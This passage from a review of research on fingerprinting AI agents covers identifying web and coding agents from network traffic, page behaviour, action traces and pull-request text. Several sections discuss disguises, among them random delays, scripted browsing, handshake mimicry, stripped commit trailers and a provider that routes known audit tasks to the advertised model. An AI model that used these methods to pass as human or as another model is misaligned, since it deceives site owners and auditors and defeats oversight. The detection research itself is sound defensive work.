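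Three of the agents (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) are open-source harnesses, which the researchers ran on GPT-5.4-mini. The others were the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini agents, each running on its own company's model. For comparison, 30 people worked through the same pages, and three traditional crawlers (programs that follow links automatically) made 30 visits each. A classifier then labeled each run after training on the others. The table gives the F1 score for each type of visitor, with overall accuracy in the last row.

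| Visitor | Timing | TLS | HTTP headers | Page behaviour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AutoGen | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Browser Use | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Claude | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Gemini | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Skyvern | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Humans | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Three crawlers | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | not scored |
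| Accuracy | 0.857 | 0.767 | 0.820 | 1.000 |

Including the crawlers raises the scores for the network layers, because their simpler software is easy to tell from a browser. For the six agents alone, F1 averages 0.58 for TLS, 0.66 for HTTP headers and 0.84 for timing.

Gemini's zeros mean that the classifier never labeled a Gemini run correctly on those layers. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents listed the same encryption methods in the same order, identified themselves as headless Chrome (Chrome running without a visible window), and left out the header for preferred languages, so the classifier had no reliable way to tell them apart. It would probably have scored well if all three had shared a single label.

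Kang and colleagues suggest that the three products may share infrastructure. A simpler possible explanation is that the researchers ran all three models in the same headless browser, which would make the connections look alike. A computer-use model returns clicks and keystrokes, while other software runs the browser.

Some network clues point to particular software. In 89% of its requests, Browser Use sent Sec-Fetch combinations that no real browser would produce. AutoGen's requests usually identified the browser as Microsoft Edge in one header and headless Chrome in another. About 13% of Skyvern's connections seemed to come from a second program, not Chrome.

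Other clues probably identify the machine rather than the agent or person using it. Browser Use and Skyvern preferred a different encryption method from the other four, but Chromium sets its order of preference according to whether the processor has hardware support for AES encryption. All the human participants used one of the researchers' laptops, so the high TLS score for humans may come partly from recognising that laptop. When the researchers removed the features most likely to reveal the source of a connection, the TLS score for humans fell from 0.97 to 0.84, and the average F1 over all visitors fell from 0.74 to 0.71.

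Page behaviour distinguished every agent from the others and from the humans without error. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT typed their entries key by key, while Skyvern filled in text without keystrokes. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the hidden hover button, and the other four agents skipped the last scenario in all 30 runs. Several of these differences depend on the particular pages the researchers built. The sample is also small. Even if the runs are independent, 30 runs without a mistake are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 10% for any one agent.

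A site that wants to block or redirect an agent must decide before the visit ends. After three requests, the combined layers reached a macro-F1 of just over 0.60, mostly because of the TLS and HTTP data, but that would be a weak basis for turning visitors away. Headers arrive with every request, while some TLS and connection features appear only after several. The score for page behaviour rose steeply as clicks and keystrokes accumulated. Timing did well over complete visits but stayed at around 0.30 through the first 30 requests, because an agent's usual pace is hard to judge from a few gaps. Kang and colleagues suggest placing a harmless page in front of protected content to collect evidence.

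The experiment was a closed-set test on one site, with one set of tasks and Chrome-based browsers. The researchers did not hold out later versions of the agents to test how quickly the fingerprints go out of date, but they expect the classifier to need regular updates.

### The cost of copying every layer

Kang and colleagues argue that an agent trying to pass as human would need a lot of effort to copy all four layers at once. They rate TLS as the hardest to copy, because the imitator has to alter the browser's encryption code. Realistic page behaviour comes next, and timing and headers need only moderate effort. They say an imitator who copies only some layers would leave contradictions, and they cite earlier work in which a single imitated session was enough to expose the imitation. They leave testing to future work.

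The argument holds for careless disguises. AutoGen's conflicting browser names are the sort of mismatch that changing a user-agent string causes. The ranking of difficulty is less convincing, because MARK reads handshakes with utls, a public software library that can also mimic arbitrary handshakes, so an imitator doesn't have to write that part from scratch.

Posing as another agent may be even easier. Anyone can install Browser Use and connect it to a different model. The handshake and the odd headers would then be genuine, because the same software would produce them, and some of the page behaviour would probably stay the same too. It is unclear whether MARK would detect the change of model, since the researchers ran all three open-source harnesses on the same one.

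An impostor can't install a company's hosted agent, so it would have to imitate the agent's browser and machine. But the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini agents looked nearly identical on the TLS and HTTP layers. If one of them posed as another, a site could learn almost nothing from those layers and would have to rely on timing and on what the visitor did on the page.

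## Clicks, scrolling, typing and pauses on web pages

Kang and colleagues got perfect scores for all six agents using page behaviour, but they could not tell from their experiment how much of that came from the models. In two larger studies, Lugoloobi and colleagues kept the harness fixed and changed the model, while Wang and colleagues (FP-Agent) compared finished products, which can differ in both harness and model.

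### From events to features

A web page can include a script that detects each click, scroll and keypress. The browser supplies details, such as a click's coordinates and the element clicked, and the script records the time. MARK's script keeps these events in memory and normally sends them when the visitor leaves the page or hides the tab. Sending them sooner would add requests to the network traffic that MARK also measures.

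Lugoloobi and colleagues used live Wikipedia and Amazon pages. They don't run either site, so they injected their script into the agent's browser, where it stood in for one that the site might serve. They then reduced each session to 41 numbers, or features. A shortened, invented session shows how this works:

| Time | Event |
|---:|---|
| 5.0 s | Click at (640, 60), on the search box |
| 8.0 s | Key: c |
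| 8.1 s | Key: a |
| 8.2 s | Key: t |
| 8.3 s | Key: Enter |
| 9.3 s | Results page opens |
| 15.3 s | Click at (300, 400), on a link |

The time to first action is 5 seconds. The six gaps between events have a mean of 1.7 seconds but a median of only 0.55, because two long pauses raise the mean. One key in four is "structural", meaning it gives a command (Enter, Tab, an arrow) or deletes text instead of adding a character. One click in two falls in the top quarter of the window, where search bars usually are. Other features measure how far the visitor scrolls, how often it reverses direction and how often it uses the back button.

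The long pauses come from the agent's working cycle. Between 9.3 and 15.3 seconds, the harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, the model picks an action, and the harness carries it out. The pause includes the model's computing time and any network and page-loading delays. The short gaps between letters probably reflect the harness more than the model, because the harness can type a whole word after a single decision by the model.

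### Fourteen models in one harness

The main experiment used Midscene.js, a harness that shows the model a screenshot and turns its reply into browser actions. The fourteen models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Gemini models, as well as nine open models that the researchers ran on their own server. Every model attempted the same tasks once each. Half the tasks went into training, and the researchers kept a quarter back for the final test, so the classifier never saw a test question during training. The best of the five classifiers was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Its F1 scores were:

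| Task set | Site | Average of 14 models | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHop | Wikipedia | 0.79 | 0.96 (Seed-2.0-Lite) | 0.64 (Qwen3.5-9B) |
| FRAMES | Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.97 (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.53 (Gemini-3-Flash) |
| WebShop | Amazon | 0.74 | 0.93 (Seed-2.0-Lite) | 0.45 (GLM-4.6V-Flash) |
| DeepShop | Amazon | 0.73 | 0.88 (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.58 (Gemma-4-26B) |

Blind guessing would score about 0.07. The averages of around 0.75 are a better guide to what a site could expect than the paper's headline figure of 96%.

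A model's skill at the tasks had almost no relation to how easy it was to identify. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the FRAMES questions correctly and had an F1 of 0.69, while UI-TARS, a small model specialised in operating screens, answered 3% correctly and had an F1 of 0.90. UI-TARS finished only 10 of the 75 questions within the limit of 40 turns. Repeatedly reaching the limit probably leaves a recognisable trace, so some of the high F1 scores for weak models may reflect how they fail.

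The classifier needs a fair amount of behaviour to work well. Averaged over the four task sets, macro-F1 was 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, compared with 0.75 for complete sessions. Each keypress counts as an event, so the first ten may amount to one click and a short search term, which may be why the score was still only 0.29 after 20 events. The early scores are probably lower than they could be, because the researchers trained the classifier on complete sessions, which contain more clicks and pages than partial ones. A site that trained its classifier on partial sessions might recognise its visitors sooner.

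Less than a third of the training data was enough to enrol a model with close to the best scores. For three of the task sets, that means about 50 sessions per model.

### Pauses and choices

Timing features influenced the classifier most: how much the gaps between events varied, the average time between clicks, and the time to first action. As in the network experiments, the classifier might be recognising the server rather than the model.

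Lugoloobi and colleagues tested part of this by running three open models on vLLM and SGLang, two inference engines (software that loads a model and computes its output). The table gives macro-F1 with all the features, with timing alone, and with only the features describing the agent's actions. Guessing among three models would score about 0.33.

| Trained on | Tested on | All features | Timing only | Actions only |
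|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| vLLM | SGLang | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| SGLang | vLLM | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Both | vLLM | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Both | SGLang | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

The classifier's score falls by 0.09 to 0.14 on an unfamiliar engine when it uses all the features, but barely changes when it uses actions alone. The models therefore differ in their actions as well as their pace. The test did not vary the graphics cards or the location of the server, which might matter more. The speed of a commercial service also depends on how busy it is.

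### Models the classifier has never met

For the open-set test, the researchers left out one model at a time, trained the classifier on the other thirteen, and measured how well it could tell the left-out model's sessions from theirs. They report this as AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a random session from the left-out model as less familiar than a random session from one of the thirteen. The AUROC was above 0.60 for most left-out models and highest for GPT-5.4, at 0.84 on 2WikiMultiHop.

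Seed-2.0-Lite's failure on 2WikiMultiHop, mentioned earlier, recurred on DeepShop and WebShop. Its AUROC was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.38 respectively, all below the chance level of 0.5. At 0.38, the classifier tends to score Seed-2.0-Lite's sessions as more familiar than those of the models it was trained on. A likely reason is that a closed-set classifier learns only to tell enrolled models apart, not to recognise behaviour from outside that group.

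Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that a site could treat an "unknown" result as a cue to collect samples of a new model. With an AUROC near 0.60, though, the site would either get many false alarms or miss most new models. This poor detection also matters for impersonation, because an unenrolled model that already resembles an enrolled one needs to change less of its behavior to pass as it.

### Two disguises

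The first disguise added a random delay between the agent's actions, drawn uniformly between zero and a maximum. A classifier trained on ordinary sessions dropped sharply in macro-F1 as the maximum grew. Training on delayed sessions recovered most of the loss. The retrained classifier gave more weight to features that delays don't change: the spread of click positions, the share of structural keys and the share of clicks that landed on links.

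Random delays also average out over many pauses. A delay drawn evenly from 0 to 5 seconds lengthens each pause by 2.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 seconds. Over fifty pauses, these delays slow the agent by about two minutes but add only about 0.2 seconds of uncertainty to the mean pause. If the models' own pauses are fairly steady, an observer who knows how the delays are distributed can subtract 2.5 seconds and still tell a model that usually pauses for four seconds from one that pauses for five.

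The second disguise was the fixed browsing procedure described earlier. It cut macro-F1 from 0.92 to 0.44 for four models shopping through Browser Use, where guessing would have scored 0.25. Retraining on disguised sessions raised the score to 0.96, higher than the original classifier's score on undisguised sessions, perhaps because the procedure made each model more consistent from one task to the next. A third classifier, trained on equal shares of ordinary and disguised sessions, scored 0.889 on the ordinary ones and 0.910 on the disguised ones. A site with samples of both kinds therefore doesn't need to know in advance which it will face.

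Retraining works only if the observer has labelled samples of the disguised behaviour. Fitting the classifier to fourteen models takes about three seconds, but collecting the main set of traces took about three days and $2,890 in fees to model providers. To label disguised sessions, a site has to identify the disguise and run each candidate model under it. Anyone can do this when the disguise comes with a popular harness, by installing the harness and recording its sessions. But if one operator writes a private procedure and changes it every week, the site sees only sessions of unknown origin, and 0.44 is probably the better estimate of its performance.

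Fayolle (2026) reports in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that stealth and anti-detection tools often made web agents easier to detect.

Both disguises tested only evasion. A test of impersonation would involve asking one model to browse like another, such as Gemma like Qwen, and counting how often the classifier answered "Qwen". When four models were told to follow the same browsing procedure, a retrained classifier distinguished them better than before. This suggests that a written instruction alone is unlikely to produce a close copy. The researchers did not test a harness that standardises the timing, click positions and sequence of actions, which wouldn't depend on how well the model follows instructions.

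### When the harness, the task or the site changes

The classifiers described earlier probably fail to transfer between harnesses because each harness shows the model different information. Midscene.js supplies only screenshots. Browser Use adds text from the page's HTML, which can include material further down the page, so a model may need to scroll less. This difference can shift the features of every model at once, so a classifier trained in one harness misidentifies models in the other.

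Training on both harnesses recovered most of the loss, which helps a site that gets visits from agents in only two, but the data needed grows quickly with more models and harnesses. Fourteen models in ten harnesses make 140 combinations. At 50 sessions each, the site would need 7,000 labelled sessions, and it would have to collect more as the software changes.

Fingerprints also depend on the site. A classifier trained on Wikipedia sessions scored 0.30 on Amazon, and one trained on Amazon sessions scored 0.26 on Wikipedia. Classifiers that combined both task sets from the same site scored between 0.71 and 0.81. This limit is acceptable for a site owner, who needs to recognise agents only on the site's own pages, but it is a serious problem for an investigator who wants to match traces from different sites.

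The high scores for Qwen3.5-27B deserve more suspicion than the paper gives them. The classifier identified the model with an F1 of 0.91 on 2WikiMultiHop and 0.97 on FRAMES, but when it was trained on either set and tested on the other, the model's F1 fell to 0.02 or less. Scores for other models also fell, but far less. Both sets consist of questions to answer on Wikipedia, with the same instructions and harness. Something besides the questions may have changed between the two rounds of data collection, such as the speed at which the server ran this model. If so, the model's high scores partly reflect the conditions during each round.

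### Seven products and their habits

FP-Agent covers seven products: OpenAI's Atlas browser and ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. Wang and colleagues built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop for keyboards and reply to a forum thread. They gave each agent run its own secret address so they could be certain which agent had made each trace. Each product did about 1,000 runs, and 56 students provided 546 more.

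The researchers compared 418 browser attributes (such as screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores) with 50 measures of typing, scrolling and mouse use. With humans included, browser attributes alone gave an F1 of 0.82, behaviour alone gave 0.999, and combining the two produced no errors.

Browser attributes did worse largely because they describe the computer. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome gave identical readings on the same Mac, and the classifier labelled all of those runs as Atlas. Even 0.82 may be too high for real use, where an agent often runs in its user's own browser. The students used their own computers, so their readings never matched an agent's.

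Typing shows why behaviour did so well. The times below are averages, in milliseconds.

| Visitor | How text gets into a field | Gap between keys | Time key is held |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Humans | Typing | 120 | 97 |
| Manus | Typing | 1.4 | 53 |
| Browser Use | Typing | 5.3 | 10 |
| Skyvern | Typing, but only the last 20 characters of a long text | 9.5 | 11 |
| Claude for Chrome | Direct filling, or typing when told to | 0.6 | 0.9 |
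| ChatGPT Agent | Pasting with Ctrl+V | – | 67 |
| Comet | Pasting by program, after Ctrl+A on Windows | – | 3.0 |
| Atlas | Pasting by program | – | – |

ChatGPT Agent pressed Ctrl+V even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Skyvern and Manus often jumped straight to the part of the page they needed, while most of the others scrolled in short bursts. A person moves the pointer across the page between clicks, but with all seven agents it appeared directly at the next target.

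Much of this comes from program code. Skyvern's source sets a delay of 10 milliseconds between keys and contains the rule about the last 20 characters, and neither depends on which model is used. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, reached a similar conclusion after recording 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, a browser automation library. The automation software left such clear signs that their classifiers worked without any of the features designed to capture a rhythm of pausing, thinking and acting, which the researchers had expected to reveal the agent. Their perfect detection scores need some caution because the people in the comparison were solving CAPTCHAs, a different task from the agent's. Still, fixed software behavior helps explain why FP-Agent could distinguish products almost without error.

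Those habits vary from task to task. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, F1 for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser attributes raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97, but the agents used the same machines in training and testing, which probably accounts for much of the gain. The classifier also had no "unknown" output. When Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues retested it in November for *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026), it misclassified a disguised agent as human in all 30 sessions.

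### FP-Agent and Cloudflare

Wang and colleagues also put their website behind Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many sites, and switched on both of the AI-bot controls in its free plan. Six of the seven agents still completed their tasks, whereas FP-Agent recognised all seven. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots and so had probably identified itself. It also stopped some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but the agents on the users' computers kept working.

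The seven-to-one score is not a fair comparison of the two systems. FP-Agent had trained on hundreds of labelled runs by the same agents on the same website, and it had only eight possible answers. Cloudflare had neither advantage, and a service that filters so many sites has to be very careful not to block people by mistake. Still, a site owner who relied on the free controls in this test would have missed most of these agents.

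The test of Cloudflare's free plan is also out of date as a description of the company's bot detection. On 13 July 2026 Cloudflare launched Precursor, which collects behaviour over a whole browsing session and uses it in the company's bot scores, according to *Cloudflare Precursor* (2026). Precursor is part of the enterprise service, so the free-plan test does not show how well Precursor works. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* includes a simulation that classifies the reader's cursor movements as human or bot.

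### Products against models

Side by side, the two main studies look like this:

| | Lugoloobi and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible labels | 14 models | 7 products and humans |
| Harness | The same for all | Different for each product |
| Sessions per label | Up to 1,050 | About 1,000 (546 for humans) |
| Websites | Wikipedia and Amazon | One built for the study |
| F1, familiar tasks | 0.73–0.79 | 0.999 |
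| F1, new task on the same site | 0.41–0.56 | 0.63–0.80 |
| Strangers | One model left out at a time | Not tested |

The scores in the table are based on behaviour alone. The gap on familiar tasks is expected, because two products can differ in a line of code that has the same effect in every run, such as pasting text instead of typing it. Two models in one harness share that code, so the classifier has to tell them apart by their pace and choices, which vary from run to run.

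A site could combine the methods by first recognising the harness and then applying a model classifier trained for it. Recognising a company's own agent may already narrow down the possible models, since the company usually decides which ones it runs. Recognising an open-source harness such as Skyvern narrows them down much less, because anyone can connect it to a different model. To detect a change of model within Skyvern, the site needs a model classifier trained on the usual model's behaviour in that harness, on the same site and preferably on similar tasks.

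An impostor who installs Skyvern automatically reproduces its typing and scrolling. The pauses and link choices of the model usually used with Skyvern are harder to copy, but a site that checks only for Skyvern does not examine them.

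## Tool calls, file edits and pull requests of coding agents

Much of a browsing agent's fingerprint comes from its harness's code, which in Skyvern's case adds a fixed delay between keystrokes. Coding agents expose more of the model's decisions. Someone who runs one on their own machine can see which files it opens, when it runs the tests (programs that check whether the code works) and what it does when they fail. Once the work reaches GitHub, other people see only the finished code and the text that comes with it.

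### One bug, three routes

In the LIDAR study, Wang and colleagues asked models to repair a small Python function, is_blank, that mishandled strings containing only spaces. In one round with the OpenCode harness, DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 reread the edited file before finishing. MiniMax M3 explained its steps as it worked, looked at the existing tests and other uses of the function, and ran the tests successfully.

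The repair may need only one line, so three models could easily write the same one. The request doesn't specify how much to read first or whether to check the result, and the models differed on both. Someone who keeps only the final code loses this evidence.

The order of steps provides information that is lost when they are only counted. For example, two agents may each run the tests once, one before its last edit and the other after it, so only the second has checked its finished work.

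In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) tested whether agents with similar success rates work in different ways. From 143,209 recorded runs on real bug reports, they picked 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. They compared each pair on six measures, including the number of actions, the share spent exploring and the number of test runs. Every pair differed reliably on at least two measures. When they split one agent's runs in half, the halves differed reliably on at least two measures only 6.4% of the time.

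*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that on one task that both models solved in all five attempts, Claude Opus 5 averaged 62 actions and 12 test runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 15 actions and 3 test runs. Both models passed the same tests, but their code may have differed. The paper also reports that model families with indistinguishable success rates differ in how often they backtrack.

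### Six short runs

A LIDAR user gives an agent three small tasks, each in two versions, rather than waiting for it to do something revealing in its ordinary work.

| Pair | Task | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | Repair is_blank | The prompt doesn't mention testing | The prompt tells the agent to run the tests and report the result |
| Recover | Run the tests, repair a function that recognises even numbers, confirm that the tests pass | The tests run normally | The first test run stops with a temporary error |
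| Resolve | Trim usernames and make them lower-case, without changing the tests | The tests agree with the instructions | One test wrongly requires capitals to stay |

Each version starts in a fresh session, and the six runs together make one sample. A program then translates the harness's log into a common set of terms. The program can't rely on tool names alone, because a single shell tool can read a file, edit it or run a test.

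Each sample becomes 272 numbers, of which 144 describe what happened in a particular version, such as whether the agent looked into the temporary error or simply tried again. The other 128 give the average and spread, across all six runs, of measures such as how often the agent ran commands. Wang and colleagues left out model names and response times, so a slow server can't be mistaken for a habit of the model, which was a concern with the browsing classifiers.

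LIDAR measures the squared distance from a new sample x to each of a model's fifteen reference samples m from the same harness:

d² = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)

Here Σ records how much the features vary, and vary together, between samples from the same model. A gap in an erratic feature therefore counts for less than an equal gap in a steady one, and two features that rise and fall together don't count twice. Before measuring, LIDAR moves each reference three quarters of the way towards its model's average, which softens the oddities of single samples. A model's score combines the distances to its n references:

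score = log [ (1/n) × Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ² / 2t) ]

The second Σ is an ordinary sum over the references. The parameter t, which Wang and colleagues set to 4, controls how quickly a reference's influence falls with distance. The model with the highest score is the candidate. A separate classifier then accepts the candidate or returns "unknown", based on how close the match is and how far the candidate is ahead of the other models.

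### How well the references work

The first row below comes from the closed-set test of 24 models described earlier, and the other rows come from the open-set test.

| | OpenCode | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right model named, closed set | 91.39% | 98.89% | 96.30% |
| Enrolled model accepted and named correctly | 75.83% | 70.83% | 72.96% |
| Outsider falsely accepted | 15.00% | 11.67% | 12.33% |
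| Balanced accuracy | 80.42% | 79.58% | 80.32% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the correct acceptance rate and the share of outsiders' samples that LIDAR rejects. In the closed-set test, Model Equality Testing, the best of three existing methods, identified the right model in 67% to 81% of cases.

The researchers developed LIDAR on OpenCode and OpenHands, then used the same features and settings on mini-swe-agent with new references. The 96.30% result on mini-swe-agent is good evidence that the method carries over to a new harness once someone has enrolled the models in that harness. The researchers did not test it on an agent whose harness is unknown.

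The open-set figures are less reliable because they come from only four unenrolled models, with fifteen samples each. All four had close relatives among the enrolled models, which makes the test reasonably hard. The false acceptance rates represent nine of 60 samples for OpenCode and seven of 60 for OpenHands, and a different choice of unenrolled models could easily change them.

Wang and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, averaging the results over OpenCode and OpenHands. The full method named the right model 95.1% of the time. Accuracy fell to 88.2% without the Resolve pair, 91.7% without Recover and 92.4% without Verify. It was 87.9% with version A alone and 90.6% with version B alone. These last two results don't prove that pairing the versions matters, because dropping one also halves the number of runs.

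Using only the averages and spreads gave 93.5% accuracy, so the details of each version add less than two points. Accuracy was only slightly lower with nine references per model than with fifteen, at 94.0%. A simpler standard classifier reached 94.6% on the same features. Most of LIDAR's accuracy therefore seems to come from the features it measures, and only a little from the scoring formula.

Wang and colleagues grouped related features and calculated how much each group contributed to a correct identification. The largest group typically supplied 10% to 12% of the evidence, and it took 25 to 31 groups to reach 80%. An imitator who copied one habit, such as testing after the last edit, would therefore change only a small part of the evidence. But a single instruction to work more cautiously might change many habits.

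### Disguises that leave the work alone

The two disguise tests used six models, three from the GLM family and three from Qwen. In the first, a system instruction told the model to hide or change its identity. LIDAR still identified the right model every time in the OpenCode harness, but its accuracy in mini-swe-agent fell from 97.2% to 91.7%. The second test changed only the agent's final message, by adding a notice that its identity was withheld, deleting model names and tidying the spacing. LIDAR's accuracy didn't change in either harness.

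The second result is unsurprising because the tool calls, file edits and earlier messages all stayed the same. The first is more informative because an instruction can influence everything the model does. However, this instruction targeted only the model's name. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, neither test shows that LIDAR would resist targeted imitation.

A dishonest provider may be able to evade LIDAR without imitating another model. LIDAR's tasks are fixed, and Wang and colleagues assume that the provider knows them, so it could recognise these tasks, send them to the advertised model and use a cheaper one for everything else. The disguise tests don't cover this either.

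### One model in two harnesses

LIDAR needs separate references because a harness can greatly change a model's habits. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) measured this change using public records of software repairs by ten agents, each a particular model in a particular harness. The study reduced their runs to sequences of actions such as searching, reading, editing and testing, then merged frequently recurring sequences into longer "procedures".

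A classifier identified the agent behind a single unseen run with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point when no task appeared in both training and testing, so the classifier wasn't just recognising tasks. Performance varied widely between agents, however. The Agentless harness follows a fixed routine of thirteen steps and was very easy to identify. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which shared a harness, were the hardest to tell apart, with F1 scores between 0.20 and 0.30.

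Oderinwale compared agents using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two agents use the same procedures in the same proportions and 1 when they share none.

| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---:|
| Same model, two harnesses | 0.533 |
| Same model family, different generations | 0.518 |
| Model and a smaller one trained on its runs | 0.250 |

Changing the harness thus altered behaviour about as much as switching to another generation of the model. But the first row covers only one model, Claude 3.5, and one of the two harnesses was Agentless, which gives a model almost no choice about the order of its work. The difference might be smaller between harnesses that give the model more freedom.

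The harness can greatly affect how a coding agent edits files. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.7 made 92% of its edits with the built-in editing tool in Claude Code, but only 37% in a generic harness, where it relied more on shell commands.

The last row of the table is relevant to impersonation because SWE-agent-LM-32B was trained on recorded runs of Claude 3.7. The two had the lowest divergence of any pair, and both were unusually likely to create a file and then immediately run a test. The training was meant to pass on skill, but it also passed on much of Claude 3.7's working style. Even so, SWE-agent-LM-32B was one of the two easiest agents to identify, so the training did not make it a convincing imitation of Claude 3.7.

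### Settings and task mix

Badertdinov and Golubev tried to recognise complete set-ups, each consisting of a model, a harness and settings such as reasoning effort. They profiled each set-up with eight averages, then matched its profile from one half of the code repositories to profiles from the other half. The closest match was correct 85.1% of the time among all 111 set-ups and 85.5% among the 107 that shared a generic harness, so differences between harnesses can't explain the result.

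However, each profile averaged roughly 600 runs, so the score is little evidence of whether a single session can be recognised. The set-ups also hadn't all attempted the same tasks, and the mix of tasks may have helped identify them. A smaller test avoided that problem by giving sixteen set-ups the same tasks in five programming languages. Matching profiles across languages worked 90.3% of the time, but only 56.3% of the time for the hardest split of the languages.

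Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before acting, also changes the fingerprint. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 averaged 31 actions per task at low effort and 54 at the highest. It reviewed its changes after the last edit in 13% of runs at low effort and 67% at the highest. If a vendor raised the default effort without announcing it, an auditor using old reference fingerprints might conclude that the vendor had replaced the model.

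### Pull requests give agents away in prose

A project maintainer who receives an agent's pull request usually has no record of the steps that produced it. *AgenTag* tests how well the agent can be identified from the pull request alone, using 33,580 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Its classifier learns to represent pull requests as points in an abstract space, with those from the same agent close together. It then attributes each pull request to the agent whose average point is nearest.

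It reached a macro-F1 of 0.840. F1 weighted by each agent's share of the pull requests was 0.957, largely because Codex wrote 65% of them and was easy to recognise. On a more balanced sample, weighted F1 was 0.890 with the descriptions and commit messages (the notes attached to each saved change) and 0.589 with the code alone. Adding 41 measurements, such as message lengths and the number of files changed, to the text raised the score to 0.909. Also adding the code gave 0.907.

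Four ways of representing the code all did poorly at identifying the agent. The three that used neural networks covered only the first 4,000 characters of added code, which may have excluded useful evidence, but the fourth, based on simple counts, had no such limit and did worst. Earlier research on human programmers, however, found that code style was the best clue to the author. Agents may write more alike than people do because their training favours conventional code.

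The agents' prose varies more. Codex's median commit message is 35 characters long, while Claude Code's is 231. Copilot opens 97% of its pull requests with an "Initial plan" commit.

### Removing the agent's own label

Many agents also identify themselves. Claude Code normally ends a commit message with a "Co-Authored-By: Claude" line, called a trailer. *AgenTag* removes such markers in three stages, starting with trailers, then links and template text that point to the tool, and finally the tool's name anywhere in the prose. The table gives F1 using only the descriptions and commit messages.

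| Agent | How the dataset identifies it | With markers | Without markers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Codex | Link to OpenAI's platform | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| Copilot | Its own account | 0.985 | 0.971 |
| Devin | Its own account | 0.945 | 0.878 |
| Cursor | Name recorded as committer | 0.832 | 0.739 |
| Claude Code | Trailer | 0.717 | 0.446 |

The scores for Codex and Copilot barely change, so hiding their names would do little to conceal them. Claude Code's score drops sharply, but its higher score was partly circular because the dataset finds Claude Code's pull requests by the trailer, which the classifier could also read. The 0.446 is a better estimate of how recognisable its writing is. Having only 458 pull requests in the data also lowers Claude Code's score. With the 41 measurements added and the markers still removed, its F1 was 0.556 on the full data and 0.616 on the more balanced sample.

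Markers can also distort features that seem to describe writing style. With trailers in place, 84% of Devin's commit messages ran over several lines, compared with 28% without them. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026), an earlier study by the same researcher, left the markers in and reported a weighted F1 of 0.972. Codex stood out for its short commit messages, but the study concluded that it stood out for long, multi-line ones. It had measured how useful message format was for recognising Codex, which doesn't show whether the messages were long or short.

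The fingerprints remain fairly reliable in unfamiliar conditions. With text without markers, the classifier's macro-F1 fell from 0.805 to 0.738 on repositories it hadn't seen, and to 0.749 on later pull requests. When the researcher left one agent out of training, the classifier's AUROC for telling that agent's pull requests from those of known agents averaged 0.837. Ten labelled examples were enough to add the missing agent, but macro-F1 over all five agents was then only 0.674.

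### Single commits and copied habits

In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on commits from 1,226 repositories to test whether an agent's commits can be distinguished from a person's after the agent's markers are gone. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.859, but agents wrote only 5.9% of the test commits, and two thirds of the commits it flagged at the chosen threshold were labeled as human-written. Some of those labels may be wrong, since people can use an agent without saying so.

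Much of the signal came from message length: the typical Claude Code message had 73 words, and the typical human one had 10. When the researchers compared only commits of similar size from the same repository, one detector's AUROC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, close to chance. Telling Claude Code to write short messages might therefore hide much of the difference between it and a person, but the researchers did not test this.

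Copilot's fingerprint depended partly on template text in its commits. A detector trained in June 2025 scored an AUROC of 0.83 for Copilot that July and 0.61 the following May, then recovered to 0.78 in August without retraining. Scores were low when fewer commits contained "Initial plan" and other template text.

Features like these are easy to copy. Claude Code lets users replace its trailer with any text, and anyone can add Claude's trailer to a commit that Claude didn't write or start a pull request with "Initial plan". Posting from Copilot's own account should be much harder, so the account is better evidence of Copilot's involvement than the wording of the pull request. None of these studies measured how often the classifier was fooled when one agent was asked to write like another.

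### What each label refers to

The three main studies all speak of identifying the source of an agent's work, but their labels refer to different things.

| | Wang and colleagues (LIDAR) | Oderinwale | *AgenTag* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Model, in a known harness | Model and harness together | Product |
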